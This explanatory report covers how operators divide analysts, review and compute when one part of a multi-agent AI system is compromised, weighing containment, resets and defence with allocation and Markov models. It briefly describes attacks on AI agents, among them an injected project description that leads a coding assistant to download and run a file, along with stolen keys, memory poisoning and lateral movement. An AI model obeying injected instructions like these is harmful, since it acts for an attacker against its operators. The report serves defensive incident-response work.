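# Whether to Divert Resources to a Compromised Part of an AI System Under Attack

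## The decision, the options and the scarce resources

Many of the AI systems that companies and public bodies now run combine language models, programs that act on the models' output, data stores, keys to other systems, and monitoring software. An attacker can take over one of these parts while the others keep working. If the attack continues, the operators, who run the system and answer for it, have to divide their few analysts, reviewers and machines between the compromised part and the rest of the system. Soldiers and computer security teams have long faced similar choices. AI systems make the choice harder because their parts act quickly and without supervision, and because several parts often depend on the same model, memory or keys.

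### The parts of a deployed AI system

The AI system is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in and produces text. An agent is a model with a task, some instructions and permission to act. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes agents as relying on a model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions.

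Agents act through tools, which are outside functions such as a web search, a database query or a payment service. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, defines memory as a persistent or semi-persistent data store that retains information across interactions. Many systems also have a retrieval component, which searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the text the model reads. Credentials are the secret keys or tokens an agent uses to prove its identity to services and other agents. An orchestrator decides which agent or tool acts next. Monitors check what the agents do and can raise an alarm or block an action.

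When a customer requests a refund, for example, the orchestrator passes the message to an agent, the agent looks up the account, and the model proposes a refund. The agent then calls the payment tool with its credential, a monitor checks the call, and the memory store records the outcome. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of ways to attack such systems, describes this process as a loop of planning, choosing a tool, executing and updating the state, which runs until the agent reaches its goal, uses up its budget or refuses.

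A subsystem is any part of the system that operators can run, watch or shut down separately, such as one agent, a memory store or a tool server. It is compromised when it does, or is able to do, what an attacker wants instead of what the operator wants. The definition includes ability because an attacker may hold a working key for days before using it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also warn that a compromised agent can leak data or disable defences while appearing to function normally.

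Prompt injection is the route peculiar to language models. The attacker writes instructions into text that the model will read, either by typing them to the model directly or, in the indirect form defined in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), by planting them in external data that the model consults. This works because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands. If a user asks it to set up a popular software project whose description contains a line telling the AI to download and run a file, the assistant may follow that instruction. Filters and clearer separation of roles help, but according to the survey they are not yet reliable.

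An attacker who steals an agent's keys can act under its name without altering the model, and the logs look legitimate. Keys can be stolen when an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or protects them poorly. Memory poisoning is slower, because the attacker plants a false fact or hidden instruction in the agent's memory and the agent reads it in a later session as its own record.

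The attack routes differ in how long the damage lasts, which affects every later decision. In Dehghantanha's classification, an injected prompt lasts for the session, access through an over-broad cloud credential lasts as long as the token, and poisoned content stays in the agent's memory. Restarting an agent may therefore clear an injected prompt but do nothing about a stolen credential.

One of the agencies' invented scenarios shows why operators cannot deal with the compromised part in isolation. A company uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up accounts, and adds an outside scheduling component with broad access. An attacker compromises that component. The agent keeps relying on permissions it checked once and stored, and the attacker moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

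### What runs short during an attack

Response resources are whatever is scarce during the attack: analyst hours, human review, monitoring compute, uncompromised spare capacity and the attention of people who can order a shutdown. Operators can buy little of this at short notice.

Analysts have to establish what happened, where else it happened and how to stop it. NIST, the United States standards agency, advises against handling incidents first come, first served, because resources are limited. Its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) also lists estimating the size of an incident among the hardest parts of the work. Analysts must search both the known targets and other likely ones, and a superficial search can let the attack continue elsewhere unnoticed. So while analysts repair one agent, they are not searching the others. Each question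 takes longer to answer when AI is involved. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) notes that models are opaque and that the same input may not produce the same fault twice. The logs are also very large, and much of their content is repetitive.

Human review means having people read and approve what agents propose to do. Agents can work faster than people can follow, even on an ordinary day. During an attack, defenders also add to the demand for review by requiring human approval for actions that used to go through automatically. The Coalition for Secure AI lists human approval among the temporary safeguards that operators switch on to contain an incident.

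Monitoring compute is the machine time that automated checks use. The six agencies recommend running several independent monitoring systems and having a second agent validate new tasks before execution, all of which takes machine time. They also describe "sponge" attacks, in which the attacker deliberately uses up computing power, memory or calls to outside services. If the monitors and the agents share a pool of resources, such an attack leaves both short.

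Clean spare capacity consists of machines and software copies that the attacker has not reached. In *Operations with Degraded Security*, Garfinkel and Dinolt (2011) would ideally keep the isolated system running for study while staff rebuild on new hardware, which requires two sets of machines. According to NIST, an organisation may have to replace the hardware of all its compromised systems if the intruder is highly sophisticated and some of their methods remain unknown. Few operators keep enough spare hardware to do this.

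The last scarce resource is the capacity to make decisions. NIST notes that senior leaders may hold the authority to shut down or rebuild critical services. In the coalition's sample division of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out, legal staff advise and the communications team is informed. This is orderly for one model, but with three subsystems in doubt, the same commander has three such decisions to make, probably on incomplete evidence, while the attacker keeps working.

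### Five things operators can do

Reinforcing a compromised subsystem means committing extra response resources to keep it running and regain control of it. This preserves the service, which may be very valuable if customers have no substitute. It also usually takes more analyst hours than any other option, and the subsystem stays exposed during the work. Garfinkel describes a related but inferior approach using the military term "battleshort", which means bypassing safety features to finish a mission. An organisation that has spread malicious software to all its desktop computers, and has no time to rebuild them, might move its critical work to other networks, strip attachments from email and keep using the infected computers. Reinforcement differs because it includes an effort to remove the attacker.

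Containing a subsystem means cutting or narrowing its links, permissions and credentials so that the harm stays inside it. For an AI system this can mean disabling tools, limiting the rate of requests or revoking keys. Containment protects neighbouring subsystems and can save analysts' time, since NIST observes that it keeps an incident from overwhelming the organisation's resources. It also removes function, sometimes more than operators expected. During the Morris worm of 1988, an early self-spreading program, several organisations disconnected from the internet and so lost access to the tools for analysing and removing the worm. In 2007 the Naval War College disconnected its network to clean its Windows machines, which by Garfinkel's account made it hard for staff and students to do anything else. The attacker also learns from a disconnection that the defenders have noticed.

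The AI Safety Institute warns that people who can stop an AI system but cannot find the cause of its behaviour are liable to stop too much of it, up to the whole system. Stopping only the compromised part therefore requires some analysis first, which uses some of the few hours available to respond.

Abandoning a subsystem means shutting it down and no longer defending it. Operators recover all the effort it would have taken, but they lose its service until something replaces it, and they lose the chance to observe the intruder there. The shutdown ends the harm only if the attacker has nothing that can still be used from outside the subsystem, such as a copied key.

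A reset goes further. Operators abandon the running copy and rebuild the subsystem from a version they believe to be clean. Garfinkel and Dinolt concede that after a successful intrusion the cheapest way to recover is typically to wipe the machine and reinstall everything. A reset may save analysts a long search through a system they no longer trust. But it takes the subsystem out of service for a time, uses clean capacity and destroys evidence about who got in and how. The supposedly clean version may also contain the weakness that the attacker exploited, or the malicious software itself. With an AI agent, the problem may lie in a memory store that the rebuilt agent reconnects to within minutes, rather than in the copy that was replaced.

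Watching means leaving the attacker's access in place for a time and observing it to learn its extent. Garfinkel compares it to a police officer who observes a burglar to find out whether there are accomplices. What operators learn may keep them from clearing one foothold and missing others. Meanwhile, the harm continues and the observation ties up analysts and monitors. NIST calls the deliberate delay potentially dangerous because the attacker could gain further access or compromise other systems.

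Operators can combine these options. They can contain an agent now and reset it tonight, or narrow its permissions while they watch it. Garfinkel and Dinolt distinguish remediation (working differently while security is degraded) from recovery (returning to a sound state), and complain that most organisations skip straight to recovery. Operators can also hold some effort in reserve, which makes sense if the visible attack may be a diversion from another target.

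Others drew up such menus before AI agents were in use. Odell (2016), in *Data to Decisions*, wrote one for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that did the work for the chief information officer of the United States Department of Defense. Odell's purpose was to get decision makers past a choice between accepting a risk and paying to reduce it. The paper offers four responses to an asset that is vulnerable or already under attack:

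- Terminate: give up the capability. The degradation stops, but the owner may have to replace what is lost, the adversary may realise that the defenders have found him, and nobody can observe him there any longer.
- Tolerate: leave things as they are. This avoids spending on low-impact assets and buys time to study the adversary, while the damage goes on and the study takes resources of its own.
- Transfer: turn to an alternative. This calls for precise knowledge of what is technically available, often for money, and for cooperation from outside parties.
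- Treat: repair or reduce the problem. Treatment takes time, funds and know-how that the original solution may not contain, and it opens a chance to improve the design or to feed the adversary false information.

The choice between these options depends at least on what the defenders know of the adversary's capabilities, the adversary's incentive to use them against the target, and how much the asset matters to the organisation. Terminating corresponds closely to abandoning, and tolerating covers both watching and neglect. Treating unhelpfully combines reinforcement and reset, which draw on different resources. Containment is not listed as a separate option. The three-page paper reports no trial of the scheme, so its value lies in its list of gains and losses. Odell mentions fiscal limits, but the three inputs omit what matters most during an attack, which is how much an extra hour of work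 would achieve in one place compared with another.

### A running example, and what past effort is worth

Consider a company that runs three agents. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Agent | State when the alarm sounds | Loss per hour if misused |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Compromised | 10 units |
| Payments | No known compromise | 20 units |
| Reporting | No known compromise | 10 units |

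The three agents share one model, one memory store and one credential service, and the company has 12 analyst-hours available. The loss figures cover only misuse, not the cost of having an agent out of service. On a first look, the payments agent deserves the most protection and the customer-service agent has the most urgent need. A weakness in a shared component could expose all three agents at once, which complicates both judgements.

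Now suppose the analysts have worked on the customer-service agent for seven of their 12 hours without regaining control of it. Those seven hours are gone whatever the company decides, and so is anything the attacker has already taken. The company should therefore count only the losses that the remaining five hours can still prevent, even if switching to another agent feels like wasting the first seven. If five more hours would end the misuse of the customer-service agent two hours sooner, they would save 20 units. If the same five hours, used on the payments agent, would prevent three hours of misuse there, they would save 60. A new team with five hours and the same prospects would face the same comparison and should reach the same answer.

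The factors NIST suggests for ranking incidents fit this reasoning. They include how critical the asset is, how the incident affects operations and data, how far the attack has progressed, who the attacker is and how recoverable the damage is. Effort already spent is not on the list, although NIST offers the factors only as examples and does not discuss whether past effort should count.

Past work can still matter if it affects what further work would achieve. If the seven hours have brought a repair to within one hour of completion, the analysts should probably finish it, because the benefit is large for one hour of work. If they spent the seven hours on three failed attempts to remove the attacker, those failures are evidence that a fourth attempt would also fail and that the estimate of two hours saved was too high.

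## How to divide response effort between subsystems

The basic rule is to send the next analyst-hour to the subsystem where it will prevent the most expected loss, meaning the loss from misuse multiplied by the probability that the misuse is happening. Another hour on the company's most valuable subsystem, or on the one in the worst state, may prevent little loss if the analysts already there have done most of what they can or if nothing they do will help.

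Most response work has diminishing returns. The first analyst on an incident may revoke a stolen key within minutes, but a sixth mostly waits for the other five. Operators who put each hour where it prevents the most harm will therefore work on the most urgent subsystem until another hour there prevents no more harm than an hour elsewhere. After that, they divide the remaining hours so that the next one would prevent about the same amount of harm in each subsystem they are working on. They can improve any other split by moving an hour from where it prevents less harm to where it prevents more.

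In *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, Koopman (1953) wrote that the problem of dividing limited effort between two related tasks comes up constantly in operations research, the mathematical study of practical decisions, and solved some illustrative cases. NIST describes incident management as overseeing the responses to all incidents and shifting priorities and resources as needed, but gives no formula for doing so.

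To apply the rule, operators have to estimate how likely each subsystem is to be compromised and how much sooner an extra hour of work would end the compromise. *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) presents a model that uses both estimates, though for computers on a network rather than AI agents. Before the attack, the defender spends part of a budget on making the computers harder to compromise. After the attack, monitors report on each computer, and the defender divides the rest of the budget among the computers for clean-up. This second stage resembles the decision operators face after an alarm.

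### From an alarm to a probability

Each subsystem has a monitor that either raises an alarm or stays silent. The monitor's true-positive rate, p, is the chance of an alarm if the subsystem is compromised, and its false-positive rate, q, is the chance of an alarm if it is not. The operators also start with a prior probability of compromise, γ, which is their estimate before they look at the monitor. After an alarm, Bayes' rule gives

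probability of compromise = pγ / (pγ + q(1 − γ)).

After silence, 1 − p replaces p and 1 − q replaces q.

The running example listed the customer-service agent as compromised, but real operators would have an alarm and would seldom be certain. Suppose the company knows that an attacker is active somewhere in its systems and, before looking at the monitors, gives each agent a 50 percent chance of being compromised (γ = 0.5). The monitors on the customer-service and reporting agents catch 90 percent of compromises and raise false alarms on 10 percent of healthy agents. The payments monitor catches 80 percent and raises false alarms on 20 percent. Only the customer-service monitor sounds.

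The probability of compromise is then 0.9 for customer service, 0.2 for payments and 0.1 for reporting. Payments is twice as likely to be compromised as reporting, even though neither monitor raised an alarm, because a missing alarm from a poor monitor is weaker evidence that a subsystem is safe. These probabilities also depend on the company's prior estimates. If its prior for the customer-service agent had been only 0.1, the same alarm would have raised the probability to 0.5.

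### Why the split follows a square root

The model treats the time needed to recover a compromised subsystem as random, with an average of

1 + ε / (δ + X).

Here X is the effort the operators assign now, and δ is the recovery capacity the subsystem already has, such as an automatic restart. Recovery runs at half its top speed when δ + X equals the constant ε, so a larger ε means recovery takes more effort. If ε is 1, δ is 0 and time is in hours, the average recovery time is two hours with one analyst-hour, 1.5 hours with two and 1.25 hours with four, and it never falls below one hour however much effort is assigned.

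The expected cost of a subsystem is its loss per hour (v) times its probability of compromise times its expected recovery time. Effort changes only part of this cost. With δ at 0, that part is v × probability × ε, divided by X, and a small addition to X reduces it at a rate of v × probability × ε, divided by X squared. Doubling the hours on a subsystem therefore cuts the value of the next hour there to a quarter. If one subsystem has four times as much at stake as another, it should get only twice the hours, because at that point the next hour is worth the same in both. The best number of hours for each subsystem is proportional to

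√(v × probability of compromise × ε).

When subsystems already have some recovery capacity, the formula divides the total of new and existing effort in these proportions, then subtracts what each subsystem already has. If the result is negative for a subsystem, it gets nothing and the operators redo the division among the others. A subsystem gets nothing when the first hour of work on it would prevent less loss than the next hour elsewhere. This never happens when δ is 0, because a compromise in the model then lasts forever if nobody works on it.

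Paarporn and Xu proved the square-root split in *Preventive-Reactive Defense Tradeoffs in Resource Allocation Contests*, for an earlier model in which the defender has no monitors. Adding monitors only multiplies each subsystem's value by a probability, so the same proof works.

### The three agents

With ε at 1 and δ at 0 for every agent, the split of the company's 12 analyst-hours takes only a short calculation.

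| Agent | Loss per hour if misused | Probability of compromise | Expected loss per hour | Square root | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Payments | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Reporting | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The expected loss is 10.5 units for customer service, 5 for payments and 1.5 for reporting, a total of 17. Responders spend the hours assigned to the two silent agents searching them and cleaning up whatever the search finds, since either agent may already be compromised.

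A company that assigned ten hours to the customer-service agent and one to each of the others would expect to lose 19.9 units. The tenth hour on customer service reduces the expected loss by only 0.1 units, while a second hour on payments would reduce it by 2. An alarm in one subsystem justifies sending the largest share of hours there, but not nearly all of them.

Of the 17 units, 14 come from the first hour of recovery time, which no amount of effort can remove. The split affects only the rest, which is 3 units at best and 5.9 under the lopsided plan.

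Dividing the hours in direct proportion to expected loss works no better in this model than dividing them equally when δ is 0. The proportional plan gives 7.7, 3.4 and 0.9 hours and leads to a total loss of 17.5, the same as ignoring the evidence and giving each agent four hours. The plans tie because giving the low-risk agents too little time under the proportional plan does as much harm as giving the high-risk agent too little under the equal plan. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) shows that, similarly, security screening in proportion to people's prior probability of being a threat is no more efficient than sampling everyone uniformly. The best screening policy also uses the square root, so someone nine times as likely to be a threat should be screened three times as often, as Scientific American explained.

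The square root also makes the split fairly tolerant of bad estimates, which is useful because operators will rarely have good ones. Suppose the true probability for the customer-service agent is 0.5 instead of 0.9. The best split becomes roughly 5.1, 4.6 and 2.3 hours, but a company that kept to 6, 4 and 2 would lose only 0.05 units more than with the best split.

The result depends somewhat on how quickly returns diminish, and the model's formula for this is an assumption. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, noted the same difficulty in search theory, where the standard solution assumed that detection depended exponentially on effort, which suited many military uses but not all others. If each analyst-hour instead halved a subsystem's remaining avoidable loss, starting from 9, 4 and 1 units, the best split would be 5.4, 4.3 and 2.3 hours, which still gives customer service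 a little under half.

Existing capacity can make a larger difference. Suppose the reporting agent has automatic recovery worth three analyst-hours, so that its δ is 3. Adding analyst time there would at first reduce loss by about 0.11 units per hour. If all 12 hours go to the other two agents, split 7.2 to 4.8, more time on either would reduce loss by about 0.17 units per hour. The reporting agent should therefore get none of the 12 hours, even though its chance of being compromised has not changed.

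### What containment is worth

Besides choosing how fast to recover, the company can reduce the loss per hour by containing the customer-service agent, for example by letting it answer questions but not issue refunds. Suppose this lowers the agent's loss from 10 units an hour to 2.5. Its expected loss per hour then falls from 9 to 2.25, which has a square root of 1.5.

The best split is now 4 hours for customer service, 5.3 for payments and 2.7 for reporting. Payments gets the most, although its monitor still hasn't raised an alert. The expected cost drops by about 8.1 units, from 17 to about 8.9. The company should therefore contain the agent if the service lost over the whole restriction costs less than that saving.

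Almost all of the saving comes from containment. If the company contained the agent but left its analysts in the old 6-4-2 split, the cost would be 9.1, only slightly worse. Analysts cannot shorten recovery below one hour, but containment lowers the cost of that hour. This is a strong argument for looking at permissions before staffing.

The break-even point, the largest loss of service that containment can justify, depends on the estimates. The company loses the service whether or not the alarm is true, so a weaker alarm justifies a smaller loss. At a 0.5 probability that the customer-service agent was compromised, containment would be worthwhile only if the loss of service were less than about 4.6 units. Containment work also takes time. If it used two of the 12 hours, the original break-even point would fall from 8.1 to about 7.7 units.

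### Better monitors and prevention

The clean-up budget is whatever remains after the company pays for prevention, which the model covers in an earlier stage. In that stage, the probability that a computer is compromised is Y / (Y + P), where Y is the attacker's effort against it and P is the defender's spending on hardening it. Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues find that a defender with better monitors should spend more on prevention and keep less for clean-up. They explain that good monitors let the defender target the clean-up precisely, so it needs less money.

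The proof of this is weak. It shows that an alarm from a better monitor is stronger evidence of compromise, but the next step, that the defender will therefore want to make compromise less likely, does not follow. Silence from a better monitor is also stronger evidence of safety, and the probability of compromise, averaged over alarms and silences, equals the prior however good the monitor is. The paper also solves the problem numerically with a budget of 10 units, and total spending on prevention did rise as the monitors improved. That is reasonable evidence for the pattern in the cases tried, but only the informal argument supports the stronger claim that prevention should rise at every computer.

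They also conclude that monitors help mainly by encouraging prevention, not by making the response more precise. This seems too strong. Suppose two agents each lose 10 units an hour if misused, each is 50 percent likely to be compromised, and the company has 12 hours of response effort to divide between them. Without monitors, its best option is to split the hours evenly, for an expected loss of 11.7 units. With perfect monitors, it can spend all 12 hours on one agent whenever only that one is compromised, which reduces the expected loss to 11.25. Prevention is fixed in this example, so the gain, though small, comes entirely from a better response.

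During an attack, spare monitoring compute may do more good on agents that seem safe than on the one everybody is watching. More information about an agent that is already 90 percent likely to be compromised would hardly change where the analysts go, whereas an alarm from an agent the company thought safe could change it a good deal. In the paper's simulation with two computers, the benefit of monitoring peaked when the probability of compromise was about 0.1 and fell on either side. The paper also states a theorem about perfect monitoring, but it is contradictory, because the benefit is supposed to rise steeply as the probability of compromise at one computer increases from zero and also to fall at every probability above zero.

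Paarporn and Xu prove how a defender should split a budget between prevention and recovery when the attacker also chooses the best strategy and the defender cannot see which computers are compromised. If the attacker is weak enough, the defender may do best to spend the whole budget on prevention. As the attacker gets stronger, the share for recovery should rise, until the whole budget goes to recovery because prevention would achieve too little.

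In the running example, a company planning ahead with 12 hours and the same ε and δ would reserve about 3.7 hours for recovery against a negligible attacker and about 5.9 against an attacker with 12 hours of effort. It would reserve all 12 if the attacker had more than about 61 hours. So even a company that expects only weak attacks should not spend its whole budget on prevention. In this model, preventive effort, unlike recovery effort, goes to each computer in direct proportion to the damage that a compromise there would cause, because the attacker divides its effort the same way.

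### Spending where attacks have landed

All of these calculations need estimates of value and probability, which operators may not have during an attack. A defender could instead put more effort wherever attacks have already occurred. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) shows that this can work nearly as well as planning ahead, although security managers tend to regard it as merely reacting to the last problem.

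The model is a map of the steps an attacker can take through a system, for example from a web server to the database behind it. In each round, the defender divides a fixed budget among the steps. The attacker then chooses a path and collects a reward at each point it reaches. Money spent on a step raises the attacker's cost of using it, but the increase is smaller if the step has a large "attack surface", meaning that it is hard to defend. After the attack, the defender learns which path the attacker took and how hard each step on it is to defend, but learns nothing about the attacker's rewards or the steps no attacker has used.

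The defender gives each step a weight. Each time the attacker uses a step, the defender multiplies that step's weight by a factor, which is larger if the step is easy to defend. The defender then divides the budget according to the weights, so effort gradually shifts toward the steps the attacker has used.

The main theorem compares this strategy with the best fixed defence that someone could have designed with complete knowledge of the system. Over T attacks, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds the average profit against that fixed defence by at most

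B√(log E / 2T) + B(log E + w) / T,

where B is the budget, E is the number of steps and w is the average of one divided by each step's attack surface. The gap shrinks towards zero as attacks accumulate. Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for the attacker's return on investment. Both hold even if the attacker knows the defence in advance, and neither requires the attacker to behave rationally.

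The reactive defender can even outperform a planner who misjudges what the attacker wants. If only one of ten equally defensible targets is valuable to the attacker, a planner who does not know which one must spread the budget evenly, which gives the attacker ten times the return it would get against a fully informed defence. The reactive defender learns which target matters from where the attacks go.

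However, the guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. With three possible steps, each with an attack surface of 1, the permitted gap is about 44 percent of the budget after ten attacks and about 10 percent after 100. These are worst cases, and actual performance may be much better, but the guarantee is of little use for a single incident in which the attacker makes four or five attempts.

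It also rests on some demanding assumptions:

- No single attack is catastrophic. A run of small fraudulent refunds fits this, but a leak of the entire customer database does not, because there is no later round in which to use the lesson.
- The defender can move the budget freely. Reassigning analysts is fairly cheap over a quarter, but it is harder within an hour, when each of them has to learn an unfamiliar agent.
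- The defender sees each attack. One made with a stolen credential may pass unnoticed.
- Each unit of defence on a given step adds the same amount to the attacker's cost. The authors think this reasonable for a manager's view of a budget, but not for single repairs, where a patch either closes the hole or does not.

The theorem also measures the attacker's profit, not the company's loss. An attacker may gain little from something that costs the company a great deal.

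For the company in the running example, the result supports putting more effort into the route the attacker used to reach the customer-service agent, for example by screening incoming messages more strictly. It does not support continuing to fight inside an agent that the attacker already controls. Barth and colleagues also advise defenders not to overreact to the most recent attack, but to count all past attacks and give older ones steadily less weight.

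### What the models leave out

The square-root formula treats each subsystem as separate, so it assumes that an hour spent on the customer-service agent does nothing to protect payments. If an attacker could move from the first to the second, the formula would undervalue work on the first. Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues list this kind of dependence as an open problem, along with attackers who adapt to the defence. Their model fixes the attacker's effort in advance, so it leaves out an attacker who sets off an alarm at the customer-service agent to draw analysts away from payments. The reactive theorem covers misleading attacks because it holds for any sequence of attacks, but only on average and only if the company can survive the attack that the others were meant to hide.

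The formula gives bad advice when operators cannot recover a subsystem. Suppose the customer-service agent is so thoroughly compromised that its ε is 100 instead of 1. The formula now assigns it nearly 11 of the 12 hours, and the company would still wait about ten hours on average for it to recover. The total expected cost is about 105 units. The formula directs effort to the hardest case because the model assumes that losses continue until the repair is complete and doesn't include the option of switching the agent off.

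If the company switched the agent off and this ended the misuse, it could spend 8 of the 12 hours on payments and 4 on reporting, at an expected cost of 5.75. Abandoning the agent would then be worthwhile if the lost service cost less than about 99 units, and rebuilding it might reduce that loss. Operators should therefore decide which subsystems to shut down or rebuild before they use the formula to divide hours among the rest.

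## When to defend, reset or wait

Whether to defend a subsystem or rebuild it depends on how often attacks come, how quickly they succeed and how well each response works. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) combines these quantities in a model small enough to solve by hand. A Markov decision process describes a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state and on what its operators do.

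### Three states and three actions

In Kreidl's model, a system is normal, under attack or failed. It is under attack while the attacker is still working towards a goal, and failed once the attacker reaches it. The customer-service agent would be under attack while an injected prompt steers one of its sessions, and failed once the attacker held a credential that can issue refunds. The agent is compromised in both states, but while it is under attack, the defender can still stop the attacker from getting the credential.

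At each step the operators see which state the system is in and choose one of three actions:

- Wait. A normal system comes under attack with probability a, and an attack in progress succeeds with probability f.
- Defend, for example by killing a process the attack depends on. This stops the attack with probability d. If it doesn't, the attack can still succeed with probability f.
- Reset. This always returns a system under attack to normal, but after a failure it works only with probability r.

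Kreidl's model assigns a penalty of A to each step in which an attack continues, F to each step in which a failure continues, D to each step of defence, and R to each reset. Kreidl assumes that F is at least as large as R, and that R is larger than D. Defending roughly corresponds to reinforcing. Waiting differs from watching because the model assigns no value to what operators learn about the attacker.

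Operators can choose among three actions in each of three states, which gives 27 fixed policies. Kreidl shows that only three can be best. Under all three, operators wait while the system is normal and reset it after a failure, so the policies differ only in what operators do during an attack.

### What each policy costs

The measure is the average cost per step over a long period. Resetting as soon as an attack begins costs

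aR / (1 + a).

Waiting until the attack succeeds, and only then resetting, costs G / Q, where

G = a[rA + f(1 − r)F + fR] and Q = af + r(a + f).

Defending throughout the attack, and resetting if the defence fails, costs

[(1 − d)G + arD] / [Q + d(r(1 − f) − af)].

All three formulas come from the same calculation. The system goes through cycles of normal running, attack and sometimes failure, and the average cost is the expected cost of one cycle divided by its expected length.

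In the three cases below, a is 0.1, f is 0.2, D is 2 and R is 10. On average, the system therefore runs normally for ten steps, and an unopposed attack takes five steps to succeed.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a reset works after failure (r) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance that defence works in one step (d) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cost per step of an attack (A) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
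| Cost per step of a failure (F) | no effect | 20 | no effect |
| Average cost of waiting | 0.94 | 2.65 | **0.66** |
| Average cost of defending | **0.49** | 1.46 | 0.98 |
| Average cost of resetting | 0.91 | **0.91** | 0.91 |

In the first case, operators who reset at once lose 10 units every 11 steps. Those who wait lose 5 units to the attack and 10 to the reset over a 16-step cycle, so their average loss per step is only slightly higher. When operators defend, attacks last about 1.7 steps on average and only one in six succeeds. They lose about 5.8 units over a cycle of about 11.8 steps, which is by far the lowest average loss of the three policies.

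Resetting is the best choice in the second case because a failure now causes a very large loss. Once the attack succeeds, operators need two resets on average to end the failure, and they lose 20 units in the step between them. The defence also prevents too few failures. If it worked half the time, as in the first case, defending would narrowly be the best choice, at 0.90.

The third case illustrates Kreidl's main result that defending during an attack can cost more than it saves, even when operators detect every attack at once. Defence lengthens the average time between failures from 16 steps to about 22, but it costs 2 units a step, works only one time in ten, and prevents failures that cost little to repair. Waiting is better unless defence costs less than about 0.72 units a step. A team that judged itself by the time since its last failure would wrongly choose to defend.

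Even a defence that always works is worse than waiting if it costs more than about 69 percent as much as a reset, assuming the same attack rates, a reliable reset and attacks that do no harm until they succeed.

### How far to trust the cases

*IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* rejected the manuscript in 2010. According to Kreidl, the reviewers thought the model was too simple and its implications had little practical relevance, and they were disappointed that the paper only summarised possible extensions. A workshop audience had liked the simplicity of an earlier version that year. Kreidl posted the manuscript in September 2025, essentially unreviewed, with an added discussion of attackers who plan strategically.

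The formulas are correct for the model as stated, and the main result needs only one example in which another response does better than defence. The reviewers' objection is stronger when the model is used to choose a response, because small changes to the model's assumptions can reverse the ranking of responses.

One such assumption is that a reset always works before the system fails. It leads to the odd conclusion that operators with unreliable resets should reset earlier. When r is below f / (f + a), which is two-thirds in these cases, resetting at once is better than waiting, whatever the costs. But rebuilding an AI agent during an attack can fail too, because poisoned memory or a shared weakness may survive it. If a reset in the second case also worked only half the time during the attack, the policy's average cost would rise from 0.91 to about 2.01, and defending would be the best choice,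 with an average cost of 1.46.

The model also counts the loss from failure step by step. If a reset always works, the failure ends in one step and F disappears from the formulas, however large it is. This does not suit a data leak, where the whole loss occurs at the moment of failure. If each failure in the third case also caused a one-time loss of just over 4 units, resetting at once would be better than waiting. In the first case, the one-time loss would have to reach about 30 units before resetting was better than defending. Waiting therefore makes sense only when operators can undo a successful attack with little loss.

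### Acting on a probability

Operators with imperfect monitors see only alerts, not the system's true state, but they can keep a running probability that each subsystem is compromised. At every step they raise it to account for the chance that an attacker has broken in since the previous step, then use Bayes' rule to update it on the new alerts. Kreidl describes this extension but does not solve it.

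The best policy is often to act only when the probability of compromise is above a certain threshold. A reset uses the same resources whether or not the subsystem is compromised, but its expected benefit grows with the probability of compromise, so if a reset is worthwhile at 40 percent, it is also worthwhile at 60 percent.

*From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) uses a simple version of this rule for containing an attack on a company network. The threshold is the cost of isolating the network divided by the expected loss from the attack. If isolation costs $15 million, the threshold is about 0.22, and the probability of attack passes it 58 seconds into the paper's example. If isolation costs $45 million, the threshold rises to about 0.66. The rule sensibly requires more evidence for a more disruptive response, but it assumes that operators must act now or never. They can still act in the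 next minute, though the attacker may do more damage while they wait.

Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, include these later costs. They count one recovery, meaning a reset of one machine, as one unit, and write η for the cost of leaving a compromised machine running for one step. Operators should recover the machine when its probability of compromise is at least

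(1 − W) / η,

where W is the extra cost they expect later if they wait now. If a compromised step costs twice as much as a recovery, operators looking only one step ahead would act at a probability of 0.5. If waiting would also add 0.4 units of later cost, they should act at 0.3.

Suppose the threshold of 0.3 applied to the customer-service agent in the running example. The alarm had raised that agent's probability of compromise to 0.9, so the company should reset it. The payments agent loses twice as much per hour. If resetting it cost the same, and waiting added at least as much to later costs, its threshold would be 0.15 or lower. Its probability of compromise was 0.2, so the company should reset it too, even though its monitor raised no alarm.

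Hammar and Stadler prove that a threshold policy is best under certain conditions, most importantly that serious alerts become more likely after an intrusion. They cite evidence that this is true of many types of intrusion. Where it isn't, a threshold may still work well, but the proof doesn't apply. They also show that if operators reset every machine on a fixed schedule, the threshold should rise as the next reset approaches, because waiting then does less harm.

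Knowing that the answer is a threshold also makes it much easier to compute. In a version of the problem without scheduled resets, an exact method had not finished after 10,000 minutes, while a search among thresholds took about 12 minutes to find a policy the paper describes as near-optimal.

Some subsystems have no useful monitor. *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs* (Avrachenkov, Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2026) studies systems whose operators can see the system's condition only when they restart it. If the expected loss from running the system never falls without a restart, the best policy is to restart after a set time, though it may be best never to restart if restarting causes too much loss. Under some further conditions, the wait should be shorter if the last restart left the system in a worse state.

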